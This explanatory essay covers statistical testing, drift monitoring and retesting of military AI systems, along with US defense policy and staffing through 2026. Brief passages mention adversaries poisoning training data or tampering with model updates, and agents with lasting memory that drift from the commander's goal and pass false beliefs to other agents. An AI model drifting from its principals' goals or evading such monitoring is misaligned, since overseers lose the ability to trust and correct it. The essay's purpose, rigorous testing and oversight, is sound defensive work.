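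A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but they count as far fewer independent trials because the frames from one flight show the same trucks from similar angles in the same light. A detector that misses a truck in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Suppose the 3,000 frames come from ten flights with 300 frames each, and the correlation between results within a flight is 0.1. The usual formula for clustered samples gives 3,000 / (1 + 299 × 0.1), or about 97 independent trials. Detecting the truck in all 97 would support a claim of only about 97% detection. If the correlation were perfect, the team would have only ten independent trials.

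### Checking the model's own confidence

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it marks 1,000 detections as 90% certain, about 900 should be correct. Designers can use well-calibrated confidence to decide when the system should hand a decision to a person. Freeman and colleagues want testers to check that a system will indicate uncertainty "rather than guess".

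Calibration, like accuracy, can fail in particular conditions. Suppose 800 of those detections came in clear weather, where 95% were right, and 200 came in fog, where 70% were right. In total, 900 of the 1,000 were right (760 + 140), so the model looks perfectly calibrated overall. But it is badly overconfident in fog, when the operator most needs a warning.

A model can be calibrated and still be nearly useless, for example if it gives every answer a confidence of 50% and is right half the time. Statisticians therefore use proper scoring rules, under which a model gets its best expected score by reporting its actual probabilities. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) proves that a widely used tree-based error measure is not one of them, because it depends only on the model's top choice. The scores Lanus and colleagues propose also use a single predicted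 label, so a tester who adopts them needs a separate measure of confidence.

Freeman and Kerr mention conformal prediction as a possible aid in planning tests. This method gives a set of possible answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. The guarantee holds only if new inputs resemble those developers used to set it up, which is doubtful when an enemy is changing tactics.

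### Combining developmental and operational results

Operational trials are scarce, so Freeman's team uses Bayesian methods to add evidence from earlier tests. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what is known before the new test, and updates it with the new data to get a posterior. If the system or its surroundings have changed since the earlier tests, the analyst can give the old data less weight.

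Suppose a system succeeds in 95 of 100 developmental trials but only 16 of 20 operational ones. Let w be the weight on each developmental trial, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (treat it as an operational trial). Starting from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely, the estimated rate is:

(1 + 16 + 95w) / (2 + 20 + 100w)

| Weight on developmental data | Estimated success rate | Probability that the true rate is at least 85% |
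|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 59% |
| 1 | 92% | 99% |

If the requirement were 85%, whoever chose the weight would have all but decided whether the system passed.

The Acquisition Innovation Research Center describes three ways to handle this, which the team compared using test data from the Stryker family of armored vehicles. The analyst can choose a fixed weight by judgment. The normalized power prior instead estimates the weight along with the other unknowns, which takes much more computing. A hierarchical model fits all the data at once and can include the assumption, for example, that reliability is lower in operational testing than in development. Freeman and Kerr report that combining the data helped, but that the results need "careful and justifiable assumptions" to be defensible.

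Analysts can estimate the weight instead of choosing it, but a small operational test contains little information about it, so their starting assumptions would still strongly influence the estimate. In the example, the chance of exactly 16 successes in 20 is about 5% with a weight of 0, 8% with 0.2 and 3% with 1. The data favor 0.2 over 1 by less than three to one.

The contractor and the program office have an interest in a high weight. The safest course is for the independent evaluators to set the weight before the operational test, give their reasons in writing and publish the results for several other weights. They should also ask why the two sets of results differ. If both tests had the same underlying success rate, four or more of the nine failures would fall among the 20 operational trials only about 4% of the time. Perhaps engineers ran the first test in clear weather and soldiers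 ran the second in fog. In that case no single weight is right, because the early data are good evidence about clear weather and poor evidence about fog. It would be better to estimate the success rate for each condition separately and share data only between similar conditions.

### Simulation as evidence

Freeman and Kerr describe a method that chooses between crude, low-cost simulations and realistic, higher-cost ones, according to how much each is expected to reduce uncertainty about the requirements. The researchers tried it on a perception system for a self-driving car. To reach the same level of uncertainty, the method needed 17 tests and cost 1.61 units. Using only the most realistic simulation took 10 tests and cost 4.34 units, while picking tests at random took 12 tests and cost 3.07 units.

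The 63% saving is in computing costs, since every test was a simulation. The team must also supply the probability that each simulation's outcome represents the system's real performance. If they set this probability too high for a crude simulation, the calculated uncertainty will fall just as smoothly, but the conclusion will be wrong.

The team's model of a hypersonic glide missile has a similar limit. The researchers varied four inputs and found that only body mass and the ratio of lift to drag contributed significantly to uncertainty about the missile's range and its final speed and angle. Engineers can use this result to decide which inputs to measure more carefully, but it doesn't show that the model is right. The researchers had no flight data and could only check that the model reproduced an earlier published one.

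### Failures over time

A success rate per trial doesn't show how long a system will run before it fails. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021, journal version 2023), by Hong, Freeman and colleagues, extends reliability statistics, Freeman's original field, to AI. Its SMART framework covers the system's structure, metrics of reliability, analysis of failure causes, reliability assessment and test planning.

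*Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarizes the framework's statistical model of failures caused by interruptive events, which may come from the surroundings, the data or the AI model. If events of type j arrive at rate λⱼ and each causes a failure with probability pⱼ, the overall failure rate is the sum of λⱼpⱼ over all event types. The probabilities depend on the system's internal properties, such as how well it recognizes unfamiliar inputs.

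Suppose that in 100 flight hours a drone meets dense fog ten times and fails 30% of the time, and meets jamming twice and fails half the time. It will average 3 + 1 = 4 failures per 100 hours. On a coast where it meets dense fog three times as often, the forecast rises to 9 + 1 = 10. Testers can therefore apply results from one region to another by using the new region's rates of fog and jamming, provided that the fog there is no thicker.

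Evidence for such models has come largely from self-driving cars. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) applies several of them to disengagements in California, when a car leaves autonomous mode. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) analyzes 479 disengagements from four companies and cautions that the count misses hazardous behavior when nobody takes over. The rate could therefore fall because the car improved or because the driver became less attentive, and the same would be true for a drone supervised by soldiers. The 2026 paper also warns against treating the analysis as evidence about AI agents' memory or how several agents behave together.

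### What language models add

Chandrasekaran, Mayer, Frase and colleagues, including Freeman as last author, apply this thinking to language models in *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (2025). They write that standard benchmarks typically leave out the context in which people will use a particular system. They want testers to check whether answers stay consistent when users repeat or reword a request, and whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

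In one of their cases, an agency is buying small drones to search disaster sites. A language model in each drone turns operators' text messages into flight commands. Operators will mostly dictate those messages, so a test with neatly typed text would miss transcription errors. Testers also need to check whether the drone turns left after 50 feet when told to, avoids commands that would send it through debris, and responds quickly enough.

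In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, O'Brien (2025), who works outside Freeman's group, turns such concerns into factors for a designed experiment. Testers can vary the user's experience, the task, the layout of the source documents and the wording of the prompt, for instance by asking the same question with and without a typo. Some prompts should contain a false assumption, and some should ask for facts that aren't in the documents, so that the right response is "I don't know". Testers can also ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer to see whether the model changes its answer.

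Repeated prompts need the same care as video frames. Asking one question 100 times measures how much the answer varies, but it still tests only one question. A claim about a whole type of task requires many different questions from many users.

In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' 2025 paper, the agency buying the drones can't see the model's training data or alter the model, and it gets one round of acceptance testing before a large purchase. Freeman argues against relying on a single round of testing, but a buyer of a finished commercial product may have no other chance to test before paying.

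## Monitoring and retesting after fielding

An agency that gets only one round of tests before buying its drones can still learn how they perform afterward, because every flight produces new evidence. But someone has to collect that evidence, notice when conditions no longer match those in the tests, and check that any repair works.

### Data drift and concept drift

Data drift is a change over time in a fielded model's inputs relative to its training data. It can be sudden, as when a unit takes a detector trained on desert images to a snowy coast, or gradual, as when blowing sand scratches the camera lens.

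Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between the inputs and the correct answer. Sudden drift would occur if an enemy started to carry missiles in ordinary delivery trucks. The trucks would look the same as the day before, but "civilian" would now be the wrong label for some of them. Gradual drift would occur if an army sold its old trucks to farmers over several years, so that "military" slowly became the wrong label for trucks of that shape.

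A new location or a damaged camera usually changes the images in ways that software can measure, but concept drift may not change them at all. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call concept drift subtler and harder to detect, and warn that an adversary can cause it on purpose. Some drift recurs, so a team that expects snow every November can test a winter version of the model in advance.

### From baseline to retest

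A monitoring loop has five steps. For the detector on the coast, with invented numbers, they might go like this:

1. The team records a baseline of normal behavior. In a typical week the detector finds vehicles in 12% of images, with an average confidence of 0.88.
2. The team sets a trigger for an investigation, such as an average confidence below 0.86.
3. When the trigger fires, analysts diagnose the cause. It could be a dirty lens, a software fault, snow or a decoy.
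4. Someone corrects the problem by cleaning the lens, retraining the model, going back to an earlier version or telling operators not to rely on the detector in snow.
5. Testers retest the system in the conditions that caused trouble and in those it used to handle well. The results give the team a new baseline.

Whether monitoring software detects gradual drift depends on the choice of baseline. In *Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework*, a set of workshop slides, Lanus, Meno and Freeman (2025) say that testers need a history long enough to detect drift. Suppose the detector's average confidence falls by 0.005 a week. The total drop from the original baseline will cross the trigger in the fifth week, but software that compares each week only with the one before will never measure a drop of more than 0.005.

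A sensitive trigger also produces false alarms. A monitor that runs once an hour makes 8,760 checks a year. If 1% of them raise a false alarm, analysts receive about 88 a year. At four hours of an analyst's time each, these take about 350 hours. If real drift occurs four times a year and the monitor catches it every time, only 4 of the 92 alarms are real, and analysts may stop taking them seriously. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that many drift detectors have high false-alarm rates, and that designing them to react quickly can raise those rates further.

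The team could wait for two alarms in a row before it investigates. If the checks were independent, this would cut false alarms to about one a year, but one foggy hour tends to follow another, so the team should expect more. Waiting for a second alarm also delays the response to real drift. If drift has a 50% chance of setting off any one check, the average time to detect it would rise from two hours to six. That delay hardly matters for an inspection camera in a depot, but it could be disastrous for a missile-warning sensor.

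### Monitoring without the correct answer

Once the system is fielded, nobody knows the correct answer for every image, so the team can't simply track accuracy. It can track the inputs, including brightness and any combinations of conditions missing from the training data, and how often the model gives each label and with what confidence. It can also run a second model and count disagreements, record how often operators dismiss alerts, and watch for slower responses or rising memory use.

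These measures all give indirect evidence. If the share of images with vehicles jumps from 12% to 30%, the detector may have gone wrong, or an armored division may have arrived. None of the measures would reliably reveal the missiles in the delivery trucks, because the images, labels and confidence would look normal and a second model would probably make the same mistake.

To find concept drift, the team has to establish the right answer for at least a sample of cases, for instance by checking images against later reconnaissance. The sample should include images in which the detector found nothing, because operators' corrections reveal false alarms but seldom reveal vehicles that everyone missed. Changes are also hard to detect quickly with small samples. If analysts check 100 images a week and the true accuracy is 90%, the weekly figure will usually fall between 84% and 96%, so a drop to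 85% could easily pass unnoticed. Pooling four weeks narrows the range to about 87% to 93%, but then the team may learn of the problem a month late.

### Matching the schedule to the system

The June 2025 position paper did not sort systems by how much they change. Three months later, Lanus and colleagues did:

| Type of system | When to test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Static: built, tested, then deployed | Once, at the end of development | The schedule assumes that nobody goes back to revise the design |
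| Updated periodically | At fixed intervals, such as nightly after retraining | Testers miss faults if they test less often than developers update |
| Learns while in use | Near-continuously, when set criteria trigger a test | Nobody can test every input, so testers need triggers, a baseline and a long history |

If developers retrain a model every night and testers examine it once a week, six versions out of seven go into use untested.

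The schedule is one part of TRAITES. A test team first lists the AI's risks according to the stage of its life cycle, the problem it addresses, the type of learning algorithm, and its interactions with people, other components and the environment. The team then picks test methods and metrics to reduce each risk. For example, an attacker might poison the first batch of training data or tamper with a model update after deployment, and a test for one won't necessarily detect the other. The main example in the slides is cognitive electronic warfare, in which systems use machine learning to identify, jam or evade radio signals, and some continue learning as they operate. TRAITES is still a recommendation, and the slides report no trial of it.

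The TRAITES slides, which bear Freeman's name, narrow the call for continuous testing considerably, since their schedule gives some AI systems only one test. However, the schedule's table sorts systems only by how the systems themselves change. Elsewhere, the slides list environmental change as another factor in test schedules, so even a static system still needs monitoring.

### Updates that break old answers

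Regression testing checks that an update has not broken what worked before. The overall score can rise even when an update breaks some cases. Suppose a detector gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right before an update and 920 after it. Accuracy has risen from 90% to 92%, but the update could have fixed 50 cases and broken 30.

The overall gain is probably real, since if fixes and breaks were equally likely, the 80 changed cases would split at least this unevenly only about 3% of the time. Whether to accept the update depends on which 30 cases broke. Suppose 60 of the test images show missile launchers at night, and the old version got 50 of them right. If all 30 broken cases are among them and none of the 50 fixes is, the new version gets only 20 right. Accuracy on these images falls from 83% to 33%, and a commander might well prefer to keep the old version.

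Retraining nearly always changes some answers, even on the same data. To learn how much change is normal, developers can train the old version again from a different random starting point and count the answers that flip from right to wrong. If 25 answers flip, then 30 flips in the new version would not be very surprising, unless they cluster in a condition that matters.

Test cases also become outdated. Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that testers who do not update their data, including their regression data, will evaluate new models against an environment that no longer exists. But if testers replace the old cases, they cannot compare versions. The team can keep a fixed set for comparison, add a new set that reflects current conditions, and report the two scores separately.

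### Cost, independence and scarce field data

The officials and researchers cited on these objections are not replying to Freeman directly. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, makes the bluntest statement about delay. In its January 2026 AI strategy memo, the department lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate and says the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

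The objection has some force. If an enemy has new camouflage and developers have a model that sees through it, every week of retesting is another week that troops use the worse detector. But this is an argument against repeating every test after every change, which TRAITES doesn't require. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) add in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that rushing can backfire, because operators learn to distrust and bypass a model when nobody has worked out where it fails. They also warn of operators who trust fluent recommendations too much.

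Automation can reduce the cost of retesting. A test harness is software that feeds stored inputs to each new version of a model, scores the outputs and reports what changed. Once a team has built one, rerunning 1,000 labeled images for the fiftieth update takes mostly computing time. Freeman, Robert and Wojton call for this kind of automated retesting, and the Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems likewise tells testers to automate as much as they can, including regression tests. But the expensive work remains, because a harness can't label new images or show how a tired operator responds to an alert.

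Freeman wants test experts involved early in a model's development, as does the Department of Defense in its February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing. Early involvement makes independence harder to protect, because testers who helped shape a model may then go easy on it. Too much separation also does harm. According to *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), many of the testing methods that AI researchers develop are inadequate for defense programs because the organizations that build the systems are separate from the government organizations that test them.

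The manual on operational testing proposes a compromise in which developers and testers share one test dataset, so that both evaluate the model consistently, and testers keep a second that developers never see. The second dataset contains realistic scenarios and some deliberately unfamiliar or erroneous inputs, and testers expand it over time. This approach protects the data better than it protects the judgment of the testers who use it. Each retest also weakens the protection, because developers learn a little about the hidden data when they hear what failed. Testers can limit this by reporting results in broad categories and regularly replacing some of the hidden cases.

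The manual also makes the program manager responsible for a plan that includes the criteria for retesting after fielding. A program manager has an interest in criteria that seldom trigger a retest, so an independent tester should at least review the criteria.

Field data may be scarce just where the system does worst. A jammed drone can't send back its video, and if the enemy shoots a drone down, its recordings are lost. Suppose 80 of 100 drones return, and their recordings show that the detector found 95% of targets. If it found only 50% on the 20 lost drones, and each drone faced the same number of targets, the detection rate across all 100 is 86%. Better logging helps only if the data gets back, so test teams can also recreate the suspected conditions on a range. They should report the missing flights along with the detection rate.

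### US policy and staffing at the end of 2026

US rules, as written, come close to Freeman's position. The manual requires a program's test strategy to include a plan to monitor for changes in the design or environment that may call for more testing. Testers must also enable timely detection of data drift and support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The manual sets no numerical thresholds or intervals. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes developmental testing as a continuum that supports "continuous validation" of fielded learning systems, but it is guidance and deals mainly with the period before fielding.

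In July 2026, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the Department of War's official list, still showed the manual with its original date of December 2024 and no recorded changes, so the manual still excluded generative AI. The guidebook left a fuller treatment of generative AI to later releases. Yet the January strategy calls for the department to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, so the department's main rules for testing AI in operations don't cover the models it wants to field fastest.

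The same strategy created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. Much of the manual is department policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of it. The Department of War does favor constant feedback from the field and updates that outpace the enemy. It plans to fund AI projects mainly by usage and mission impact, but usage is a poor measure of accuracy because operators can rely heavily on a tool that is often wrong.

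The operational test office also has fewer people to enforce the rules. In a May 27 memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions there that slowed the fielding of weapons. The order cut the staff from 94 to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight notes in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that the memo also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in expertise.

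The office has since regained some posts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives these figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026):

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
| Civilian posts in the cyber assessment program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
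| Programs under the office's oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) | – |

The list of programs shrank by 35%, which GAO attributes to several factors, not only the staff cuts. The list matters for AI because the office reviews and approves test plans for the programs on it. If a program comes off the list, the manual still applies, but the office no longer routinely checks whether the program's monitoring plan is adequate.

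Other offices are short of staff too. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October report that recommends action on staffing for responsible AI. At that time, the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

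A presidential memorandum of June 2026 on AI in national security requires tests before deployment, monitoring in use and the ability to cut off a system that goes wrong, according to an analysis in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office to do this work, directs no funding to it and still requires deployment within a month. They, too, regard "test now, deploy forever" as obsolete for generative models.

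According to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), Congress requires a team under the Defense Department's chief AI officer to ensure that major AI systems are assessed by 2028, and the team ends by 2030. A House Armed Services subcommittee's draft of the next defense bill includes a framework for rapidly deploying AI models and an update to policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

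### Agents that change without an update

In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. It promised rigorous testing. That August, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* whether existing methods could support such a promise. They screened 26 documents, mainly from the US, Britain and NATO, extracted 240 testing practices, and held a dozen interviews with people in defense testing, acquisition, AI evaluation and military AI policy.

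They found that these practices rest on eight assumptions that agents weaken. One is that test evidence stays valid until someone declares a change to the system. An agent with a lasting memory can behave differently next month even if nobody has touched its software. In one scenario, an agent maintains a picture of ships at sea and passes it from one watch to the next. The picture includes the agent's own inferences along with real observations, and the relieving officer can't tell them apart. Nothing prompts a retest because the software version hasn't changed.

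Richard and colleagues identify several gaps in the documented practices. Monitoring is more mature for data than for agent behavior. Regression testing is tied to declared software releases, and there is no method for setting a new baseline when an unmodified system's behavior changes. Testers also lack a criterion for telling a sensible change of priorities from a drift away from the commander's goal.

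The study's remedies follow much the same loop of baseline, diagnosis and correction. Testers first run the agent many times on the same task with the same starting memory, to learn how much its behavior varies. Even 100 runs each time may be too few, because chance could still plausibly explain a drop from 80 successes to 70 a month later. To diagnose a real change, testers can alter or clear the memory while keeping everything else the same. Correction is harder, because the agent may already have copied a false belief into summaries or passed it to other agents, and deleting the original leaves the copies in place.

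Where testers can't produce the evidence, the team suggests defining when existing evidence expires and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Fielding a system then becomes a continuing decision, which is close to Freeman's view. The agreement isn't wholly independent, since Frase has written with Freeman and the study cites the 2025 position paper. The team also ran no experiments on agents and chose interviewees through personal contacts. It saw only public documents, so classified programs may already have filled some of these gaps.
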